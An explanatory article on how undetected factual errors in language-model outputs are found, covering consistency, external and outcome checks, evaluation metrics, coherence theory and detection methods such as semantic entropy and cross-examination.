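# How undetected factual errors in language-model outputs are discovered

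## What an undetected factual error is, and three ways to find one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Some of this text is false but still reads fluently. An undetected factual error is a false statement in a model's text that no one, including the model's user and developer, has yet identified as false.

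An undetected factual error can be found by checking the statement against three things: later events, existing evidence, and other statements from the same model. It is hard to measure how many errors each method finds and which kinds it misses, because nobody has a list of the errors that remain undetected.

Much of the research calls these errors "hallucinations", a word whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Today it often means a fluent statement that is wrong about the world, and a hallucination is a factual error only in this last sense.

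### What counts as a claim

A claim is a statement in an output that can be true or false on its own. A sentence may contain several claims, and much text contains none. The rules for splitting text into claims in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude unattributed opinions, advice and speculation, but keep reports of what someone said. For example, "the minister predicts a recession" is a claim about the minister, so it can be checked whether or not a recession happens.

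A claim checked on its own needs enough context to keep its original meaning. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If someone shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that Smith opposes healthcare regulations and mark the claim false, though the original sentence was correct. They also point out that there is no clear point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists". The percentage of a model's claims that a study reports as false therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers split the text, since finer splitting can add trivially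 true claims.

### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference text contains only the author's name, it neither supports nor contradicts the date. It would have contradicted the model's answer if the model had named Charles Dickens as the author.

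Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated reference. Only a false claim is an error. The choice of reference can change the label. For example, if a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer contradicts the passage but is correct about the world. For factual errors, the reference is the world, and a source document is only evidence about it.

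Confusing the two standards can make an error count badly wrong. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put 300 questions to three small models and had a person label all 900 answers. An answer counted as an error if at least one of its claims contradicted the reference answer or was specific and untrue. The researchers then had other language models label the answers under different instructions. When GPT-5.4 was told to flag whatever the reference did not support, it wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers and missed no errors. When it was told to flag only contradictions and untrue specifics, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17 errors. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed far less between the two instructions, so the size of the effect depends on how the labelling model interprets an ambiguous request. Some of the human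 labels may also be wrong, though a second person who independently labelled 300 of the answers agreed closely with the first.

### Three checks on one company profile

Suppose a user asks a model for a profile of a small manufacturing firm. According to the profile, the founder was born in 1972 and started the firm in 1998, when she was 30. The profile also places the headquarters in Lyon and lists spring 2028 as the opening date for a second plant.

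A reader who knows nothing about the firm can tell that something is wrong. Someone born in 1972 turned 26 in 1998, so the first three claims cannot all be true. Looking for conflict among claims without knowing which of them are true is called a consistency check. It shows that the profile contains at least one error, but not which claim is wrong. Changing the founding year to 2002, the birth year to 1968, or the age to 26 would remove the conflict.

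The conflict here is a failure of logical consistency, which requires that answers to different but related questions can all be true together. Researchers also test sampling consistency, the agreement among several answers that one model gives to the same question. If the user asks for the founding year ten times and gets 1998 six times and 2002 four times, some of those answers are wrong. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) note in their review of this research, *Consistency in Language Models*. A wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, every time it is asked is called a self-consistent error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, acknowledge that their widely used sampling method does not help with such errors.

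Now the user opens the official company register, which lists 2002 as the founding year, so 1998 is false. This is an external check, which compares a claim with evidence that already exists outside the model, such as a register, a paper or a web page. The other two claims are consistent with 2002, since 1972 plus 30 is 2002, but the register doesn't confirm either of them. A founder born in 1975 who was 27 at the time would fit just as well.

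The register also lists the headquarters in Grenoble. Rereading the profile would not have exposed the mistake, because the wrong city conflicts with nothing else in it. An external check depends on a register that covers the firm and is correct, and if the user finds no entry, the verdict is "unknown". Much of this lookup is now done by verifiers, which are programs that judge whether claims are true and are often language models with a search tool.

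The need for outside evidence predates chatbots. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies programs that assign labels to cases, and uses the term "unknown unknowns" for wrong labels given with high confidence. Because the program's confidence gives no warning of these errors, the paper relies on an "oracle", an outside source of correct labels. The oracle can check only a limited number of cases, so the paper examines how to choose them.

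The remaining claim is about the plant. An external check, such as finding a press release, could show today whether the firm has announced one. No existing document can show whether it will open in spring 2028, so the user has to wait. An outcome check compares a claim with what later happens, or with the result of running or measuring the thing it describes. Running or measuring can be quick. If the profile contained a formula for converting the firm's part numbers, the user could test it on a few parts.

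### Recall, precision and AUROC

Precision and recall are two measures for comparing these checks. Suppose a batch of profiles contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a verifier flags 8 claims, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are errors, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of all errors that the check finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Neither measure is much use alone, since a verifier that flagged all 100 claims would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 10%.

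In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 Mistral answers when instructed to flag unsupported content, which gave it perfect recall and a precision of about 52%. Under the better instruction, recall was 89% and precision 77%.

Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, so someone must choose a threshold above which answers are flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks errors above correct answers, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random error a higher score than a random correct answer. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about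 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Rarer errors lower a detector's precision but do not by themselves change its AUROC. Suppose a detector flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct claims. If half of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 400 errors and 50 correct claims, a precision of 89%. If only 20 are false, it flags 16 errors and 98 correct claims, and its precision falls to 14%. Error rates in real studies vary about as widely. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of each small model's answers contained an error. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews of conference papers with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. A detector that performs very well on the first kind of material could produce mostly false alarms on the second.

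### The unknown total

The number of errors in the batch of 100 claims was given, but nobody knows that number for real output. A person can still check the eight flagged claims and confirm that six are errors, which gives a precision of 75%. Recall is six divided by the sum of six and the number of errors the verifier missed. The same eight flagged claims could therefore mean a recall of 100% if the verifier missed none, 60% if it missed 4, or 10% if it missed 54.

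Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested a checker for mistakes in published, human-written papers on AI. To measure precision, they reviewed 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Reviewing more flags would not have measured recall, because it would not have revealed the mistakes the checker missed. So they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them on average. That figure excludes any mistakes already in the papers.

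Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias, which arises because doctors mostly run the definitive test on patients whose first test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a screening programme with 500 people. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 have the disease. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have the disease, as do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detects only 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

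The corrected recall also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases instead of five, it would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. Claims that a verifier accepts correspond to the normal scans, so a study that samples a few dozen of them has the same wide uncertainty.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports recall figures for a verifier of language-model answers. The figures rest on 59 expert-confirmed errors, all from questions that the system had flagged at some point, so they exclude errors in questions it never flagged. Experts therefore checked accepted claims separately for undetected errors. Simple pooling would have given too much weight to claims that a second judge disputed, overstating the miss rate about threefold.

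Researchers have several ways to work around not knowing the total number of errors, and each limits what the result covers. Many experiments use an answer key, the set of answers or labels that researchers treat as correct. They can then count all the errors, but only on questions somebody had already answered, and any mistakes in the key can make the score wrong.

Other researchers secretly insert known false claims, called planted errors, to measure how many a checker finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions of information, which are not strictly false claims. It is unclear whether planted errors resemble naturally occurring ones, and the statistical methods for estimating the unknown total from the overlap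 between several checkers are also unsettled.

Studies of forecasts and of computer-verifiable mathematics count errors by checking claims against outcomes. They check every prediction that comes due, including those that nobody had doubted. This works only when a claim is precise enough for an outcome to show whether it was right.

For ordinary use, researchers can draw a sample of real conversations and check all of it, flagged or not, much as the two experts in *HalluPeer* read every review without looking at any detector's output. The resulting count doesn't depend on the detector, but it does depend on how many errors the readers catch. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) tested how well people spot hallucinations in answers to medical questions. AI researchers found 37% of the errors listed in the answer key, students found 22%, and one group of medical experts found 12%. They missed most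 of the errors, although between 80% and 90% of what they marked was right.

Audits of published documents avoid some of this by narrowing the task. An auditor who looks up every work cited in a fixed set of papers or court filings can count nearly all the invented references. This method doesn't count other kinds of false claims in the same documents.

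## Theory: what a contradiction proves and what agreement leaves open

A consistency check uses only the claims themselves, so we can work out its limits before running an experiment. A contradiction between two claims is much stronger evidence than agreement because it proves that at least one is false, whereas two claims that agree may both be true or may contain the same mistake.

### The P-and-Q framework

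Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in answers that no human can mark right or wrong. Suppose that, before the 2026 football World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. Nobody could have known then whether 50% was correct. But a team has to survive the group stage to win, so the model should have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it answered 40%, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, whatever happened at the tournament.

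The general rule links two relations. P is a relation among the questions, and Q is a relation that must then hold among the true answers. In the example, P is "the event in question 1 cannot happen without the event in question 2", and Q is "answer 2 is at least as high as answer 1". If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, the model is consistent with the rule when, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

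The true answers satisfy Q whenever P holds. If P holds and the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation does not show which one. Some rules involve several answers that could be wrong. Bayes' rule, for instance, requires that P(A|B) × P(B) equal P(B|A) × P(A), so a violation means that at least one of the four probabilities is wrong.

The framework also works where people disagree about the right answer, because two decisions can be hard to defend together even when each is arguable alone. Fluri and colleagues tested it on bail decisions as well as chess engines and forecasts. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

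A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real mistake, and complete if it finds every mistake. Fluri and colleagues favoured soundness, so they mainly used rules with no exceptions. Such rules miss many errors, such as the company profile's placing the headquarters in Lyon instead of Grenoble, which broke no rule. Looser rules would catch more errors, but a person would have to sort out the false alarms. Even strict rules can raise false alarms. A model should give the same answer to two wordings of one question, but a reader might reasonably take the wordings to describe different events. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that some bad ones may remain.

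The number of inconsistencies a check finds also depends on where the researchers look, and a random search can make a model look far more consistent than it is. In another experiment, they tested a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded one randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction flipped only if it had started close to 50%. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

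### Testing software without knowing the right output

The idea comes from software testing, where programmers often have no independent way to tell whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using the output of one test to design the next. Their method starts from tests the program seems to have passed and assumes the program still contains a bug.

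One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, on a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route and ask for the shortest distance from x to that point and from there to y. Those two distances must add up to the original one.

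A correct answer can also help reveal a hidden bug. Suppose a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but a bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly returns position 6 for 25. If that is right, the neighbouring entries 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7. But when the program searches for either number, it reports that the number is not in the list.

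Chen and colleagues compare their method with the "program checkers" of the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which are small programs that verify another program's output. An output that a checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one it accepts may still be wrong. Metamorphic tests have the same limitation. For example, if the route-finding program's map lacks a bridge, the program will report the same overly long route in both directions and pass the test.

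### How conflicts set a minimum number of errors

A set of conflicts can also show the minimum number of errors. Suppose a report contains claims A, B, C and D, and a checker finds that A conflicts with B, A with C, and C with D. Two claims conflict if they cannot both be true, so each conflict involves at least one false claim. The conflicts A-B and C-D have no claim in common, so at least two of the four claims are false. The conflicts do not prove that more than two are false, because errors in A and C would account for all three.

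In general, the minimum number of errors is the size of the smallest set that includes at least one claim from every conflict. It can be well below the number of conflicts, since one false claim may conflict with ten true ones. Finding the smallest set can take a computer a very long time when there are many claims. It is quicker to count conflicts that share no claims. There must be at least that many errors, though this count is sometimes lower than the size of the smallest set.

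The minimum number of errors does not show which claims are false. In the example, the false claims could be A and C, A and D, or B and C. No claim appears in all three pairs, so the conflicts do not prove any particular claim false. More than two claims could be false, and even all four, since two conflicting dates can both be wrong. The minimum also depends on the conflicts being real. If C and D only seemed to conflict because they described different years, a single false claim, A, would explain the remaining conflicts.

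Some conflicts involve more than two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three claims about height. In the first, Jane is taller than Martha. In the second, Martha is taller than Karen, and in the third, Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these can be true together, so a program that compares claims only in pairs will miss the conflict. The founder's birth year, age and founding year in the company profile have the same structure.

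The same counting applies to repeated answers. Of the model's ten answers about the founding year, six were 1998 and four were 2002. Every 1998 answer conflicts with every 2002 answer. The smallest set containing at least one answer from every conflicting pair is the four 2002 answers, so at least four answers are wrong. The register gave 2002, so six answers were actually wrong.

The smallest set can include correct answers and leave out errors. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, describe a similar practice in database management. Inconsistent data can often be made to obey a set of rules in many ways, and one common approach prefers the changes that alter the original least. They suggest that researchers could do the same when correcting the facts stored in a language model. This makes the facts consistent but not necessarily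 true. With the ten founding years, the smallest change would replace the four correct answers with the wrong one.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

If a set of claims contains no conflicts, the minimum number of errors is zero, but the actual number could be higher. Agreement can still be evidence that a claim is true, though it is weaker evidence if the model often repeats its mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The user asks each question several more times and flags the original answer if any new answer differs from it. The model repeats 30% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right answers every time. The check therefore misses 60 of the 200 wrong answers and flags the other 140. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 right answers. Recall is 140 of the 200 wrong answers, or 70%, and precision is 140 of the 220 flagged answers, or about 64%.

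The 80 false alarms are consistent with the rule that a conflict proves an error. If two samples give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, but in these cases the error wasn't in the answer that the user originally received. A consistency check can correctly detect an error in a group of answers and still raise a false alarm about a particular one.

Agreement is informative here. Of all the answers, 20% are wrong, but of the 780 that the check did not flag, only 60 (about 8%) are wrong.

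Now suppose the developer improves the model and removes 100 of the unstable errors, leaving 40 unstable errors and the same 60 stable ones. The check now finds 40 of the 100 errors, so its recall falls from 70% to 40%, even though the model is better and the check hasn't changed. If the model still repeats 90% of its right answers, there are 90 false alarms among 900 right answers, and precision falls to about 31%. The share of wrong answers among those the check doesn't flag falls only from 7.7% to 6.9%, so a user who relies only on unflagged answers gains very little from the improvement.

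Taking more samples does not help with self-consistent errors like the remaining 60. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever unstable errors disappear faster than stable ones.

### When agreeing witnesses are convincing

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses can together establish a story if they tell it independently. Each could have told many different false stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one by chance.

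A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 50 equally likely years in which a firm could have started. Each witness names the right year 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 49 at random. If one witness says 2002, the probability that 2002 is right is 40%. If another independent witness also says 2002, it rises to about 96%. The chance that both would say 2002 is 0.4², or 0.16, if 2002 is right, but only (0.6/49)², or about 0.00015, if it is wrong. With a prior probability of 1 in 50, this gives

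(0.02 × 0.16) / (0.02 × 0.16 + 0.98 × 0.00015) ≈ 0.96

Agreement is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. If two witnesses are each independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the answer they agree on is correct only 69% of the time.

The result also depends on the witnesses being independent. If one witness repeats what the other said, the probability stays at 40%. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, notes that a small influence between witnesses only weakens the effect of their agreement, while complete dependence removes it. He also points out that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality and is usually not true. Ten answers from one language model are more like one witness telling the story ten times than like ten separate witnesses, because whatever made the model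 give the wrong year once can make it do so again.

Witnesses must also have some credibility of their own. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make their story credible even if no single report had any weight. Olsson proved this wrong under the usual definition of independence. Witnesses are independent in this sense if learning one's report doesn't help us predict the other's once we know whether the story is true. A witness whose report has no weight is as likely to give it when the story is false as when it is true, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1. The ratios for independent witnesses multiply, so their combined ratio is also 1. In the example, if two witnesses pick a year at random and both pick 2002, the probability of 2002 stays at 2%.

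Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier version of this argument, later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that it assumes conditional independence, the definition of independence just given. He prefers a different definition, under which agreement between witnesses without individual credibility can support a story. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shows only that such agreement can give support, not that it always does. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, William Roche accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility, but argues that this is no objection to philosophers who base justification on coherence.

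### The impossibility theorems

Witnesses often report different things that fit together. For example, one says that a suspect has a gun, and another says that he received a large sum after the robbery. The claims in a paragraph of model output are more like these reports than like ten answers to one question. Two theorems show that, at least under certain assumptions, no score for how well such claims fit together can ensure that a higher score always means they are more likely to be true.

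Bovens and Hartmann proved the earlier theorem in 2003 and gave a short version in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). Their proof compares two sets of three claims, S and T, which can stand for two short company profiles. The table gives the probability, before any source has reported, that each profile contains a given number of false claims.

| False claims | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
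|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile S | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Profile T | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Three independent and equally reliable sources then report one claim each. Let x be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. A perfect source has an x of 0 and a worthless one an x of 1. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities in a row of the table, the probability that all three claims are true after the reports is

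a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

With fairly reliable sources (x = 0.1), this gives 61% for S and 65% for T. With weaker sources (x = 0.5), it gives 17% for S and 15% for T. The order switches at x = 0.2. Reliable sources rarely report two falsehoods, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in S. Weaker sources can easily report two falsehoods, and T has a 70% chance of containing exactly two false claims.

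A coherence score that depends only on the probabilities of the claims has to rank the two profiles without regard to the sources. If it ranks S higher, it is wrong when the sources are good. If it ranks T higher or the two equal, it is wrong when the sources are weak. (With equal scores, it is wrong at both levels, since the probabilities differ.)

This holds even though the sources are independent and both profiles start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true. It requires that the score can rank any two sets of claims and that the sets contain at least three claims. Bovens and Hartmann show that the conflict disappears for two claims with a fixed prior probability of both being true.

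Erik Olsson published a different theorem in 2005. His proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, needs only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. It covers any score that varies with how probable their story was beforehand. If two prior probabilities give different scores, one can set the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the higher score goes with the less probable story. Like Bovens and Hartmann, Olsson assumes independent witnesses with some individual credibility. But he lets the prior probability of the story vary, and in his model each report can also change how reliable the witnesses seem.

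Some philosophers accept these theorems but think that coherence is still useful. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, also described in the encyclopedia, a more coherent set was more probable in most cases under almost all the established measures. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence implies at least some increase in the probability of truth, although the increase may be modest, according to the encyclopedia. More recently, Hartmann and Trpin, in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that they find to be a particularly good indicator of truth. These results are compatible with the theorems because a score can do well on average and still fail in particular cases.

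Others reject one of the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they call one set at least as coherent as another only if it gains at least as much from its coherence at every level of source reliability. Under this rule, neither S nor T is more coherent. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) discusses several other ways to avoid the theorems. One is to hold more fixed when comparing two sets, such as the probability of each claim. The danger is that with enough held fixed, coherence leads to truth simply by definition.

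The replies don't remove the main difficulty for someone checking a model's output, which is that turning agreement into a probability of truth requires knowing how reliable the sources are and how far they depend on each other. Recognizing an error from a contradiction doesn't require that information. In the example with 1,000 answers, an unflagged answer was wrong about 8% of the time, but working that out required knowing how many wrong answers were stable. The checker can learn that only by comparing a sample of answers with the truth.

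### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Dependence matters just as much when several people or programs check the same text for errors. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and two checkers, X and Y, each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, Y catches 80% of the 20 errors that X missed, and 4 get past both. If X and Y miss the same 20 errors, all 20 remain. Each checker's recall is 80% in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

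Checkers can miss the same errors without copying each other, because some errors may be harder to find. Suppose a report contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. Two checkers each catch all the easy errors and miss 40% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent among the hard errors. Each checker misses 20 errors, and 8 of these are missed by both (40% of 40% of 50). If their misses were independent across all 100 errors, both would miss only 4. Adding a third checker of the same kind would leave about 3 errors undetected, compared with fewer than 1 under full independence.

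The joint miss rate is X's miss rate multiplied by the share of X's missed errors that Y also misses. That share was 20% with independent misses, 40% with a mix of easy and hard errors, and 100% with identical blind spots. For two language models trained on much of the same text, there is no good reason to assume the share is as low as 20%.

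## Experiments that question the same model again or ask a second one

Researchers who already know the answers to a set of questions can measure how often a model repeats its mistakes and how often another model makes the same ones. They don't give the answer key to the detectors in these experiments.

### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method of this kind. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), SelfCheckGPT samples several outputs and estimates how well they agree. It is based on the assumption that a model's answers stay the same when they reflect facts the model has learned, and vary when they don't. Suppose someone generates five more profiles of the manufacturing firm in the earlier example. If the new profiles give five different founding years, the original year gets a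 high suspicion score. But if all five place the headquarters in Lyon, that location gets a low score, even though the firm is in Grenoble.

The method needs no outside evidence and no access to the model's inner workings. Its versions differ in how they measure agreement. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested three versions in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. One compares short sequences of words, another measures the general similarity of the texts, and the third asks a language model for a judgement. A later method, MetaQA, also changes the question and checks whether the answers are still consistent with each other, much as metamorphic tests do for software.

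### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of a model's answers can make the model look less consistent than it is. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used three steps to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

The researchers first asked the model each question ten times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. They also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which gives something close to the model's most likely answer, and marked that one right or wrong.

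Next they sorted the ten answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?" They used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge whether one answer implied another. The program compared each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and started a new cluster if none matched.

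The last step was to calculate the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability that an answer falls into cluster C, and the sum runs over all clusters. The standard version calculates p(C) from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster. It performed about as well and also works when users can see only a model's text.

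Suppose ten answers about a firm's founding year fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning, because ln 1 is 0, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten have different meanings.

The score is 0.80 whether the seven matching answers give the right year or a wrong one, so it can cause a false alarm as well as expose an error.

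Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The researchers withheld the passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The results therefore apply to models answering from memory.

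The clustering can also go wrong. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate clusters and reported a likely error, even though all of the answers were correct.

Longer texts need an extra step because two versions can differ in ways unrelated to their accuracy. A model that writes a biography twice may discuss the person's career the first time and their family the second. For 21 biographies by GPT-4, the researchers had a program split the text into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The suspicion score for a claim was the average entropy over its questions, with the original claim counted among the answers. This score detected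 errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

### Cross-examination

Asking different questions about the same claim can reveal conflicts that repeating one question would miss. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from courtrooms, where lawyers question witnesses to draw out contradictions. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions based on the answers, for up to five turns, and then decides whether the claim is correct.

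In one example, the examinee's original claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner's questions were who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee's answers named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner then classified the original claim as false. The first question repeated the original one, so repeated sampling might have caught this error too. The other questions matter more when the examinee repeats its mistake, because they test logical consistency.

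Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. They report that it found over 70% of the incorrect claims with a precision above 80%, across several datasets and settings. That precision is more impressive on datasets where ChatGPT made fewer errors. A detector that flagged every claim would have had a precision equal to ChatGPT's error rate, which was 54% on PopQA but only 19% on LAMA.

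In one of the main tests, ChatGPT played both examiner and examinee, with different instructions for each role. Because both were the same model, the examiner may have learned the same falsehood as the examinee. It can also reject a claim because it has learned the right answer, even if the examinee never contradicts itself, so the examiner's verdict isn't purely a consistency check.

### Errors that survive every repetition

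These experiments mixed errors that change when the question is repeated with errors that stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, which removes the randomness, and then sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any two differed in meaning.

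They did this for nine models from the Llama and Qwen families, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and science questions from SciQ. A language model marked the answers against the answer key. In a hand review of 300 answers, its marks differed from a person's on only one. The table gives the counts for TriviaQA. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

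| Model | Self-consistent errors | Unstable errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
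| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that unstable errors become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay about as common or increase slightly. The TriviaQA counts don't fit this pattern exactly. Self-consistent errors rise sharply between the smallest models and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, perhaps because the smallest models rarely give the same answer 16 times. They then fall by about a fifth in the largest Llama model and a quarter in the largest Qwen model. Unstable errors fall by more than half over the same range, and the share of errors that are self-consistent rises with each increase in model size in both families.

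These shares limit how many errors repetition can find. Flagging every answer from Llama-3.1-70B that changes at least once in Tan and colleagues' test would catch 8,165 of 11,984 errors on TriviaQA, a recall of 68%. The same rule would catch 79% of the errors from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although that model makes almost twice as many. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer errors.

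The exact limit depends on the number of samples and the temperature. The number of self-consistent errors dropped steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so drawing many more would probably reveal few additional errors. A higher temperature might reveal more, but it would make correct answers vary more as well as wrong ones.

Rewording the question might also help reveal errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) measured how consistent models are across different prompts and found over 50% inconsistency on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. Some errors that a model repeats under one wording may therefore change under another. They conclude that existing detectors "detect consistency, not correctness".

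Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. Both tests used the same number of errors and the same number of right answers, so the difference in scores comes from the kind of error. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Method | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
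| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
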